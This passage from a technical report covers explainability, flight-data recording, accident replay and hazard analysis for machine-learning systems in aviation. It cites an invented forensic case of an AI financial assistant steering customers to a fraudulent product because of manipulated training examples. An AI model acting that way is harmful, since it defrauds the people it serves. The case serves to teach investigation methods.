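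Nguyen and colleagues recommend that reports for maintenance engineers include the model's accuracy, the results of the removal test and the agreement between training runs. These results help an engineer decide whether to use the software, but do not identify which part a technician needs to inspect.

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. Its model estimates the health of each engine component from sensor readings, then the damage, and then the remaining life. It uses 411 readable rules, and its typical error was 11.5 cycles across all types of fault. The researchers held the health estimates fixed while training the last step, so that the training could not distort them to improve the life prediction. A technician could start with the component with the worst health estimate, but would still have to inspect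 it, because a readable rule can be wrong.

Planners also need to know whether they can keep the aircraft flying safely until a convenient repair date. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) argues that heat maps do not tell them this, and proposes counterfactuals that show which changes, such as a lower load, would lengthen the predicted life. Engineers would have to confirm that the change slows the actual wear, not just the model's estimate of it.

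### Predictive maintenance in the US armed forces

The US Army introduced predictive maintenance on its Apache helicopters in 2005. Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023) reports that it had equipped 65% of its Chinook fleet by early 2022. Some of this software is relatively easy to explain. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance?* cites an Army official who describes a program on Black Hawk helicopters that contains the maintenance thresholds and detects when a part shows a worsening trend. A technician can check such a trend without understanding a neural network.

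The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in 2022. Its report, *Military Readiness*, draws on interviews with maintenance officials and visits to units. Officials said predictive maintenance had reduced unscheduled repairs, according to Airforce Technology. They also described cases involving the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 Super Hornet fighter in which it may have prevented accidents. But GAO found that the services generally lacked metrics to evaluate the results, so the evidence of benefit comes mostly from officials' recollections.

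Two decades after the Pentagon's first memo on predictive maintenance, the services also did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) lists GAO's reasons, including weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little support among ordinary maintenance staff. Better explanations might win over some of those staff, but a technician who believes a forecast still has to wait for the failure if the part is unavailable. According to Airforce Technology, the services had only begun to let units order parts before the old ones broke.

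The Cipher Brief writes that the US Air Force now reports each month how many parts its staff removed because of forecasts. This measures whether staff act on the forecasts, but not whether the parts were about to fail. To find that out, workshops have to examine the removed parts and report what they find. If 90 out of 100 parts show wear, technicians have good reason to act on the next forecast, but if only 20 do, they should look for other evidence first. Maintenance organisations also have to count the parts that failed without a forecast, because removals prompted by forecasts don't include them.

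## What accident investigators need to reconstruct

An accident investigator has to explain a single flight, while airlines and manufacturers look for patterns across thousands. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the thirteenth edition, *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

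To prevent a similar accident, investigators have to know what went wrong on that flight. Suppose a small aeroplane with the landing guidance system touches down near the left edge of the runway with the paved strip, rolls onto the strip and hits a parked vehicle. The guidance is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and half of those approaches end near the left edge. With correct guidance, a crosswind pushes pilots there on one approach in 2,000. Wrong guidance and a crosswind are therefore equally likely explanations, but the remedy would be a ban on the guidance at such runways in the first case and better crosswind training in the second. Investigators can tell which explanation is right only if they have a record of what the system did on this approach.

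Investigators may need more than a record of the flight path. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. According to the factual narrative on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes American investigation records, a ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 6:58, the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at about 9:49. From this timeline, investigators could propose more frequent scans without knowing anything about the software. But the drone also uses an onboard perception system to find a clear landing spot, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The narrative gives the drone's track to within about 150 feet of the crane, but has no information on whether any onboard system detected the crane. Investigators cannot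 tell from the track alone whether the software missed the crane, detected it too late, or had no function for avoiding obstacles in cruise.

### What a replay needs

In a replay, investigators give the recorded inputs to the same software and check whether it produces the same output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the input alone may not be enough, because the output can also depend on the model version, preprocessing, settings, random seeds and provider updates.

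Large aeroplanes and large helicopters must carry a flight data recorder, which stores quantities such as height, speed, heading and control movements, and a cockpit voice recorder. Small private aeroplanes, for which Daedalean designed the landing guidance, usually carry neither. The last column of the table assumes an aircraft with both:

| Item | What investigators need for the landing guidance system | Do present flight recorders capture it? |
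|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Original camera images, with exposure settings and times, and the position and terrain data | Position usually, images no |
| Model version | Proof of which parameters and software were running | No; maintenance records may give a part number |
| Preprocessing | How the software cropped and scaled each image | No |
| Output | Corners, calculated position and deviations, before and after smoothing | Deviations, if engineers connect the system to the recorder |
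| Confidence | Uncertainty of each output | No |
| Monitor status | The monitor's measurements and limits, and whether the guidance was on | On or off, if connected |
| What the pilot was shown | The marked picture, numbers and messages at each moment | Rarely, because few cockpits have a camera |
| What the pilot did | Control movements, speech, where the pilot was looking | The first two |

Investigators need the recorded output to check the replay, which recalculates it. If the recorded and replayed corners agree to a hundredth of a pixel, investigators very probably have the right image, software and settings. The replay has to start well before the moment of interest, because smoothing makes each output depend on earlier images.

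All the records need a common clock. If the display record runs one second late, a pilot who reacted to a change in the guidance within half a second will appear to have acted before the change.

Investigators can easily identify a model that stays fixed in service, like the networks in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). The recorder can store a cryptographic fingerprint, a 32-byte number that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If the network kept learning in flight, the recorder would have to store the changing parameters.

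### EASA's recording objectives

EASA distinguishes three uses of the data that applicants should record under objective EXP-09: the operator's safety monitoring, the manufacturer's continuous safety assessment, and the official investigation of accidents and incidents. Only the investigation requires a recorder that survives a crash. One recorder may serve several purposes. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI system.

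Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and continue as long as the system operates. The data should allow investigators to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, see when cooperation between the system and its user broke down, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. On an aircraft, the memory should be crashworthy and hold its data for long periods without power. Investigators should have the means to find the memory in the wreckage and convert its data into a readable form.

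The recording guidance does not specifically mention the model version or preprocessing. An applicant could therefore record every image and deviation and still leave investigators unable to prove which network processed them. As written, the provision on crashworthy memory also covers any airborne AI system, so the landing guidance could oblige private owners to buy a crash-protected recorder for aircraft that have never had one. EASA may relax this provision for less critical systems, but investigators would then lose evidence for the aircraft with the fewest other recordings.

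### Recorders for autonomous machines

*Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* (2009) proposed "self-forensics", in which a system logs its data and decisions in a form that software can analyse, and can send a copy to the ground at the same time. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposed an "ethical black box" that continuously stores a robot's sensor inputs, its commands to the motors and the AI's high-level decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) set out a draft open standard for such a recorder.

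*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes a United Nations proposal to equip road vehicles with an event data recorder for crashes and a separate data storage system for automated driving. *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that existing car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds of data, compared with 17 to 25 hours for a typical flight data recorder. On the approach with the paved strip, a 30-second recording would begin just below 200 feet, when the wrong corners had already been on the display for about two minutes.

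*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the Smart Black Box, which saves space by keeping valuable stretches of data and discarding the rest. But someone has to define "valuable" in advance. If the recorder kept images only when the monitor reported a problem, it would discard the images of the approach with the paved strip, because the monitor found nothing unusual. During approaches, the landing guidance system should therefore record everything needed for a replay.

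### How much storage the images take

Assume a camera with 12 million pixels, one byte per pixel and ten images per second. The second network receives a cropped image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 bytes. The system also produces 200 numbers per image, such as corners, uncertainties and monitor readings, at four bytes each. Without compression:

storage = bytes per image × images per second × seconds

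| Recorded data | Last 160 seconds of an approach | Two-hour flight | 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 19.2 GB | 864 GB | 10.8 TB |
| Cropped images | 1.3 GB | 57 GB | 708 GB |
| Numbers only | 1.3 MB | 58 MB | 720 MB |

The numbers alone would fit in almost any memory, but investigators could not use them to replay what the system did. Cropped images allow a replay, but only of the second network. If the system selected the wrong runway, investigators need the full image. A reasonable compromise is to store every cropped image and one full image per second. This takes 1.3 + 1.9 = 3.2 GB per approach, so a 64 GB memory could hold the last 20 approaches.

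Compression would save space, but common video formats alter the pixels slightly. Developers would have to show that the network still finds the corners in the same positions when it processes compressed images. Crash-protected memory also costs far more than an ordinary memory card, so the price of a recorder depends more on the casing and its approval than on storage capacity.

### From a replay to a cause

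If the replay puts the left-hand corners on the outer edge of the strip, exactly as in the recording, then the software produces this error from these images, and a momentary computer fault on the day is unlikely. But investigators still do not know which part of the scene led to the error. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) similarly argues that onboard data may allow researchers to recreate a car's behaviour, but that even extensive testing gives only a probabilistic understanding of the mechanism.

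Investigators have to change one thing at a time to identify the cause. They can replace the strip with grass, as developers would, and see whether the corners return to the runway's edge. They also need a control, such as replacing an equally large patch of grass on the right with different grass. If that also moves the left-hand corners, the editing itself may be disturbing the network. The result should also hold for images from other moments of the approach.

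A replay can also rule out a cause. In an invented case from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial company's AI assistant steers customers towards a fraudulent product. The company suspects a corrupted document that the assistant consults, but a replay with this document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider then links the behaviour to manipulated training examples.

Even if investigators prove what caused the wrong guidance, that cause contributed to the accident only if the pilot followed the guidance. The flight data would support this if the pilot steered left each time the display showed the aircraft to the right of the false centreline. If the pilot was flying by eye and a gust pushed the aircraft sideways, the wrong guidance did not contribute to the accident.

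### From an attribution map to a cause

An attribution map can help investigators choose what to change first, but they should treat it as an indicator, not as automatic proof of a cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun take this approach to evidence from inside a model, such as which training examples influenced its behaviour.

If the map highlights the outer edge of the strip, this is evidence that the strip caused the error only if investigators made the map with the version of the network that was flying and have tested that the method is faithful to that network. They also need maps from approaches on which the network placed the corners correctly. If the edge is just as bright on those maps, the highlighting does not explain why this approach went wrong. Investigators would still need the test with grass to confirm the cause, and the map adds little once they have done that test.

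Winikoff and colleagues have more confidence in explanations that come directly from a log of what the system did. For the landing guidance system, the log would show how the misplaced corners led to the wrong centreline. Investigators can check this explanation with a calculator because conventional software did the geometry. The explanation does not cover why the network misplaced the corners.

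### From a different output to a different landing

Investigators may find that the guidance would have been correct without the strip, or with a newer version of the network. This does not show that the pilot would have landed safely, because the recorded images come from the path the aircraft actually flew. Correct guidance would have led the pilot onto a different path, where the camera would have taken different pictures. The replay is therefore valid only up to the point where the paths separate. After that, investigators need a simulator that generates new images.

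They also need evidence about pilots. To find out whether switching off the guidance at 400 feet would have prevented the accident, they could ask 20 pilots with similar training to fly the approach in a simulator, without telling them what happened. If 16 land safely, the best estimate of the chance of a safe landing is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The simulator must show the strip and the runway realistically enough for pilots to judge by eye.

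This result describes pilots like the one in the accident. Recordings of how that pilot reacted to earlier shutdowns, if they exist, could make the estimate more specific. The group figure is more useful for prevention, because the next pilot will be someone else, but it would be much weaker evidence in a lawsuit about this pilot's conduct.

### Access to the model and independence from its maker

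What investigators can conclude depends on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three kinds of access, which would lead to different findings about the paved strip:

| Access | What investigators have | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Parameters, training images and labels | That wrong labels caused the error, if retraining with corrected labels removes it repeatedly |
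| Grey-box | Recordings and the installed system, but not the parameters or training data | That the strip in the image triggers the error |
| Black-box | Only inputs and outputs visible from outside | That the version they can still test makes the error at such runways |

The evidence that disappears fastest, such as the exact input, survives only if someone arranged beforehand to record it. The training data last longest and may explain the most, but the developer usually keeps them. An engineer quoted in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) first said a model was impenetrable because of the nature of neural networks, but later explained that the supplier did not want to reveal all the details.

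Annex 13 gives several States a role in an investigation, including the State of Manufacture. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* defines the State of Manufacture as the State with jurisdiction over the company that assembled the aircraft. A specialist company that trained the network may be in another country, so investigators may need that country's help to get the training data.

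The data also have to be kept until investigators need them. For aviation, the European Commission has to take into account Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, on automatic event recording, but not Articles 18 and 19, on keeping documentation and logs, because they belong to a different section of the Act. Aviation rules therefore need to specify how long a manufacturer must keep old model versions and their training images. Otherwise, investigators could recover an intact recording but have no matching network to run it on.

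Investigators will need the developers' help to use the model, but the developers have an interest in the result. The manufacturer could therefore deposit a sealed copy of each released version with the authority. Investigators could check the copy's fingerprint against the recorded one, choose the tests themselves and run them on a separate computer of the same type. The developers could watch and comment, but they should not decide which results go into the report, since a supplier may prefer an explanation that blames the pilot.

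### Keeping the recordings out of court

Investigators get more cooperation when people do not expect their evidence to be used against them. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, links investigators' access to crucial evidence with their independence and the rule against apportioning blame. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate from the safety investigation.

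Separate proceedings can still seek the same evidence. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) notes that paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 covers the non-disclosure of records. The paragraph protects cockpit voice recordings, among other records, but a State's designated authority can allow disclosure if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. It is less clear whether the protection covers pictures from a forward-looking landing camera, since they show a runway and not the crew.

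Copies create another gap, because the manufacturer may already have downloaded the same images for routine fleet monitoring, and a court may be able to demand them from the manufacturer even if the investigators refuse to release theirs. Using a single recorder for all of EASA's purposes saves money but makes such copies more likely. Pilots who expect this may object to the recorder, particularly if it also films the cockpit.

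Full secrecy would be unfair to injured passengers, who may have no other way to prove that the guidance was wrong. The images, corners and software version reveal little about anyone's private conduct, so disclosing them to courts would do less harm than disclosing voice recordings or video of the pilot. The recorder should therefore store the machine's data separately from recordings of people.

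## From a list of stakeholders to a risk assessment

An accident investigation may reveal that a pilot or mechanic lacked information they needed. Manufacturers can look for such gaps before the first flight. A list of stakeholders and their needs is a start, but it does not show which gaps could cause an accident or who has to close them.

### The method

1. **List the roles.** Include everyone whose decisions can affect the safety of a flight, from the people who label the training images to the investigators.
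2. **Describe each role's position.** Write down what people in the role decide, what information they have, how much time they have, and what they have the power to change.
3. **Ask what happens if the information fails.** Suppose that it is missing, late, wrong or misunderstood, and work out what the person would then do.
4. **Link each answer to a hazard,** meaning a condition that can lead to harm. A gap that contributes to no hazard may still be worth closing, but not for safety reasons.
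5. **Choose a mitigation and an owner.** The owner is the organisation that has to carry out the mitigation, so it needs the power to do so.

EASA already requires parts of the first two steps. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) builds on EASA's objectives CO-01 and CO-02, which require the applicant to identify the end users, their responsibilities and expertise, and their goals and main tasks. Objective EXP-01 requires a separate list of other people who need explanations. An applicant should merge the two lists and check that the result includes the operator, since the objectives do not mention it.

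Existing methods for predicting human error are narrower. When applicants use the method from the manufacturers' association GAMA (2024) for certification, it covers only errors by a qualified crew in the flight deck. It would not reveal a mistake by a mechanic or a data labeller.

The manufacturer also has to find out what people in each role would really do. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a paper about robots in nuclear sites, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend consulting representative samples of all stakeholders. In earlier work, they gave 16 people scenarios and asked what each would want to know. A question about a scenario is easier to answer than a general question about information needs. A mechanic who has never seen the landing guidance system can still say what they would check if the guidance drifted to the left after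 a camera change.

The four questions in step 3 can lead to the same hazard but different mitigations. Suppose a technician replaces the camera and releases the aircraft with the new one slightly misaligned:

| Information about alignment | What happened | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The manual contains no alignment check | Add one |
| Late | The workshop receives the new check a month after the new cameras | Ship the instructions with the camera |
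| Wrong | The manual gives the limits for an older camera | List the limits by part number |
| Misunderstood | The technician takes the message "camera OK" as proof of alignment, but it only means that the camera is sending pictures | Reword the message |

The manufacturer should then ask the same questions about each mitigation, because people can also misunderstand a new message or receive a new instruction late.

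### Functional hazard assessment and STPA

Aviation engineers identify failure conditions and their severity in a functional hazard assessment, where they examine the functions of the aircraft and its systems one by one. This need not be difficult, even when a system is internally complex. The FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B, System Design and Analysis*, gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are simply false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. The landing guidance system can fail in the same ways, by giving a false signal to abort the landing, wrong guidance that looks right, or no guidance.

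The assessment supplies the hazards and severities for step 4. EASA wants applicants to do it in the context of the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, where and how, including when it does not perform as expected. The FAA also expects the safety analysis to include reasonably foreseeable errors by crews and maintenance staff. But because the assessment starts from functions, engineers can complete it without asking who labelled the images or whether a warning notice reached every operator.

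System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better suited to such questions. It treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people, organisations or machines. For each controller, the diagram shows the actions it can take, the feedback it receives, and its process model, which is its internal representation of what it controls.

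On the approach to the runway with the paved strip, the pilot steers the aircraft using feedback from the display and the view outside. The pilot wrongly believes that the aircraft is on the centreline, and the display supports this belief. The pilot therefore steers towards the left edge of the runway, even though every part works as built.

Analysts next look for unsafe actions by asking what happens if a controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. For example, the pilot might not go around when the aircraft is off the centreline, go around because of a false signal, start the climb at 50 feet, when it is almost too late, or break it off too early. For each unsafe action, the analysts work out which beliefs and feedback could lead to it. Step 3 of the stakeholder method helps because it lists the ways feedback can fail.

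The diagram also includes the operator, which controls where crews use the guidance and relies on crew reports for feedback. If no crew notices the error, the operator receives no reports and may believe the guidance works at all its airports.

STPA and functional hazard assessment complement each other. STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks, but it does not produce probabilities or set targets for them. Analysts need the list of roles before they draw the STPA diagram, because if they leave out the contractor who labels the images, they are unlikely to find a labelling error.

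### Misleading guidance, role by role

The table applies the method to one hazard, guidance that is wrong but looks right. The cases are hypothetical, and in each one nobody has yet corrected the problem.

| Role | Decision and time | Problem with the information | Mistaken belief and result | Mitigation | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labeller (developer) | Where to mark each corner; about a minute | Misunderstood: the instructions say "edge of the pavement" | The strip is part of the runway, so the network learns the wrong edge | Instructions with pictures of strips, and a second labeller for these images | Developer |
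| Authority | Which runways to approve; months | Missing: the error rate at runways with strips | The average applies everywhere, so the approval includes runways where the network fails | Error rates for each type of runway, and no approval where data are too few | Applicant |
| Operator | Where crews may use the guidance; days | Late: a notice about strips takes six weeks to arrive | The system has no known problem, so crews keep using it | Direct notice to all customers within a day, with a list of affected airports | Manufacturer |
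| Maintenance staff | Whether to release the aircraft; hours | Wrong: the manual gives the limits for an older camera | The camera is aligned, so the aircraft leaves with guidance that is off at every runway | Alignment limits listed by part number | Equipment supplier |
| Pilot | Whether to follow the guidance; seconds | Wrong: the guidance is 10 metres off, with low stated uncertainty | The aircraft is on the centreline, so the pilot lands near the left edge | Automatic comparison with the published runway width, which switches the guidance off | Equipment supplier |
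| Investigator | Which cause to name; months | Missing: nobody recorded the images | A crosswind caused the accident, so the recommendations leave the error in place | A recorder for the images and software version | Aircraft manufacturer |

In most rows, the person who lacks the information does not own the mitigation. The pilot has seconds to prevent an error on one landing, while the developer has weeks to prevent the same error on every aircraft. The labelling instructions should come first because they affect the whole fleet and nobody later in the chain routinely looks at the labels.

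None of the six mitigations explains why the network placed the corners on the strip. Such an explanation could help the developers find the labelling error, but they would then have to correct the labels and retrain the network.

### Three barriers in numbers

Three things have to go wrong before a pilot follows misleading guidance. The network has to produce it, the runtime monitor has to miss it, and the pilot has to miss it too:

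probability = (network is wrong) × (monitor misses it, if the network is wrong) × (pilot misses it, if the network is wrong and the monitor has missed it)

This example uses invented figures for a one-hour flight with one approach. The target for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or 1 in 10 million.

| Case | Network wrong | Monitor misses | Pilot misses | Result per flight hour | Compared with the target |
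|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good display | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 5 in 100 million | Half the target, so it passes |
| Poor display | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 5 in 10 million | Five times too high |
| Monitor shares the camera | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 100 | 0.05 | 1 in a million | Ten times too high |

The FAA allows some tolerance because failure rates are never exact. For a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, it could still accept a result up to three times the target. The results for the poor display and the shared camera are higher than that. An applicant also cannot lower them by spreading the risk of one landing over five hours of cruise, because the FAA divides the probability per flight by one hour for failures that matter only in one phase of flight.

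The shared camera is worse than the poor display because it makes the monitor twenty times less effective, while the poor display makes the pilot ten times less effective. If low sun dazzles the camera, the network may misplace the corners just when the monitor fails to detect the error. The FAA lists sensors that feed several systems among the common causes of failure, and EASA wants applicants to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. Low sun can dazzle the pilot too. If the pilot then misses half of the errors, the result with the shared camera rises to 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the target.

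Each of the three figures needs evidence. To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss no more than 5% of errors, researchers would need to test 59 pilots, all of whom noticed the error. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1%, they would need about 300 examples of wrong guidance, and the monitor would have to catch them all. But a network that is wrong on one approach in 10,000 would need about three million approaches to produce 300 errors. The developers would therefore probably create most of the examples artificially, and those might be easier for the monitor to catch than real ones.

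Engineers can also run the calculation backwards to set a maximum error rate for the network. With the good display and independent monitor, the network may be wrong on at most 2 approaches in 10,000. If the applicant can claim no credit for the pilot, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. If the monitor also shares the network's camera, it falls to 1 in 2 million.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a requirement for a camera system that warns taxiing crews of "No Entry" signs. Pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so losing the warning is only a minor failure, with a target of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai takes the safety assessment's limit of 4 in 10,000 flights for missed signs and halves it to allow for an average of two signs on a four-hour flight.

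The pilot's reaction time also sets a requirement for the network. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels about 46 metres during the assumed 3-second reaction and needs another 20 metres to brake. If the camera has to detect the sign from 85 metres away, 19 metres remain for recognising it. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so the system has to recognise the sign from 12 images.

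Pai also shows that, for a model that no longer changes, the failure probability is the share of images in operation that the model gets wrong. The same image always gives the same answer, so the model itself does not fail at random. If one approach in 10,000 is to a runway the model always gets wrong, an average pilot rarely gets wrong guidance, but an owner who lives beside that runway gets it on every landing there. If the monitor also misses the error every time, the pilot is the only remaining barrier.

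### When a pilot's response counts

The 0.05 in the calculation would be hard to use in a real application. The FAA writes that quantitative assessments of the probability of crew errors are "not currently considered feasible". Yet the same guidance allows credit for crew action in both qualitative and quantitative assessments, if the crew can deal with the failure without neglecting other safety tasks and without exceptional skill or strength.

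These passages are compatible because the credit works more like a yes-or-no decision than a percentage. If pilots can recognise the indications of a failure and the response does not overload them, the analysis may treat the response as successful. If not, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The pilot's chance of missing the error is therefore either 0 or 1 in the calculation. If it is 1, even the system with an independent monitor exceeds the target tenfold. If it is 0, the calculated risk disappears, which is too optimistic for any real crew.

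The FAA expects the applicant to verify three things:

- The system really gives the indication, in all the relevant flight phases and conditions.
- Pilots will recognise it.
- They can reasonably be expected to complete the response correctly and in time.

At the runway with the paved strip, the monitor has found no problem, so the applicant cannot base the credit on an alert. The FAA also accepts other dedicated information, or the aircraft's behaviour, as an indication. The applicant could cite the marked picture or the view of the runway from one side, but would have to show that pilots notice these in time to go around, in haze and low sun as well as in clear weather.

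Simulator sessions can provide some of this evidence. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its rules and guidance for large aeroplanes, distinguishes evaluations from tests. An applicant usually runs evaluations without the agency, while the agency attends tests, which require equipment that matches the final design. A simulator is also more practical than a flight test, because a test crew may wait weeks for the right combination of haze and low sun.

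Applicants must also avoid counting the pilot's correction of a failure twice. The FAA allows them to consider the crew's ability to recognise and correct a failure when they classify its severity, though not as a replacement for sound design. They must consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. For example, an applicant might class misleading guidance as hazardous instead of catastrophic because pilots will usually correct it. If the applicant then multiplies the probability by 0.05 for the same correction, that correction has lowered both the severity and the probability. Applicants should state what they assume about the pilot in both the classification and the calculation.

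This guidance applies to large aeroplanes, and the authorities are less strict with the small aircraft for which Daedalean designed the system. But in either type, a pilot cannot respond to a failure they have not noticed, which is the reason for requiring a recognisable indication.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on untested assumptions about pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board both planes. In each case, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor. MCAS was conventional software, not AI, so engineers could trace every step of its logic, but other people involved lacked much simpler information.

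The **authority** did not have an accurate description of the function. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The pilots had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, but did not say so. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person tried, of fraud. The FAA group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, so the manuals and training materials of US **airlines** did not cover it either.

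The **pilots** were expected to manage without this information. According to Flying, Boeing gave them no specific training on MCAS because it assumed they would easily recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the horizontal tail keeps moving without a command. But the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at once. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement in a simulator without including the sensor fault or these warnings.

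The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, addresses this problem. As the NTSB summarises it, the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's functional hazard assessments. FAA guidance had allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to consider several alerts at once. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt saw a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what its crews faced.

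This finding is about the assumptions, not the crews' skill. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that Sumwalt stressed the board had not analysed what the accident pilots did, so the report does not show that better information would have saved either aircraft.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked Boeing to consider all possible cockpit alerts in its safety assessments and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). It also asked for similar reviews of most other passenger aircraft and for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. Endsley, whose account of situation awareness underlies the three-level transparency model, told the US House of Representatives that a joint review by several aviation authorities had also cited neglect of human factors. In 2023,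 a working group of the manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) took up topics including pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests.

The stakeholder method would have led analysts to ask the right questions about MCAS. In step 2, they would have recorded how long pilots had to respond and what else was happening in the cockpit. In step 3, they would have asked what the FAA group would do with an outdated description. But the method relies on honest answers, and a company that withholds a change from the authority can also omit it from a table in the analysis.

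Information alone was also not enough. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to recognise the fault and which procedure to use, but the second crash followed four months later. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act, and the FAA required new training.

### Choosing a mitigation

For the runway with the paved strip, the main choices are these:

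| Mitigation | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Add a source of position that does not use the camera | Both sources share an error, such as wrong coordinates for the runway |
| Monitor | Switch the guidance off if the calculated runway width is wrong | The width is right but both edges are in the wrong place |
| Restricted use | Forbid the guidance at runways with strips | An airport adds a strip and nobody updates the list |
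| Display | Show the marked corners and the calculated width | The pilot is not looking, or looks too late |
| Training | Practise approaches with wrong guidance | The pilot forgets, or meets a different error |

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard by design, because a redesign does not depend on someone noticing a problem in time. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a redesign that corrects all known errors of a neural network. Like the ACAS Xu prototype, their simplified collision avoidance systems use networks to compress a large table of correct advice, but a network gets some entries wrong. The developers compare the network with the table, entry by entry, and store the correct advice for every mistake in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds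 nothing there.

In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data correctly. Together, the network and its table of corrections were almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. Corrections can make even a poor network safe, but it needs a larger table of them. The guarantee covers the situations listed in the original table, but not necessarily those between two entries.

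No such table exists for photographs of runways. The developers could store corrections for images that the network gets wrong, but the camera will almost never take exactly the same picture again. They can instead use the runway's surveyed coordinates and width, which give the correct answer without describing its appearance.

A runtime monitor is a simple function, fully understood by engineers, that checks the output of a complex one and changes it if necessary. It limits the damage from a network's errors without changing the network. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, consider this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems. Their example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which uses no machine learning and in which the complex part is the human pilot. If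 the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. By the time of their paper, it had been credited with saving 13 pilots.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. It therefore acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. This restraint matters because pilots switch off systems that interrupt them needlessly. Suppose the landing guidance monitor wrongly shuts down 1% of correct approaches, and the network makes an error on one approach in 10,000. Pilots would then experience about a hundred false shutdowns for each real error the monitor caught. They would probably see the monitor as a nuisance, even if it missed very few errors.

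The cause of an error also affects the choice. EASA distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which developers can reduce with suitable data, and uncertainty due to randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, some of which will remain. If the training data contain few paved strips, adding more images of them should help. If the camera produces noisy images in poor light, more images of the same quality will not remove the noise, so it is more useful to improve the camera or restrict the system to brighter conditions.

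Restricting a system is faster than retraining it. EASA suggests studying the images with the largest errors to find the parts of the operational design domain where those errors cluster, and then limiting the system or changing its design. A manufacturer that finds such a cluster at runways with strips can forbid the system's use there within days, while it works for months on retraining and approval.

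### When explanation is the weakest mitigation

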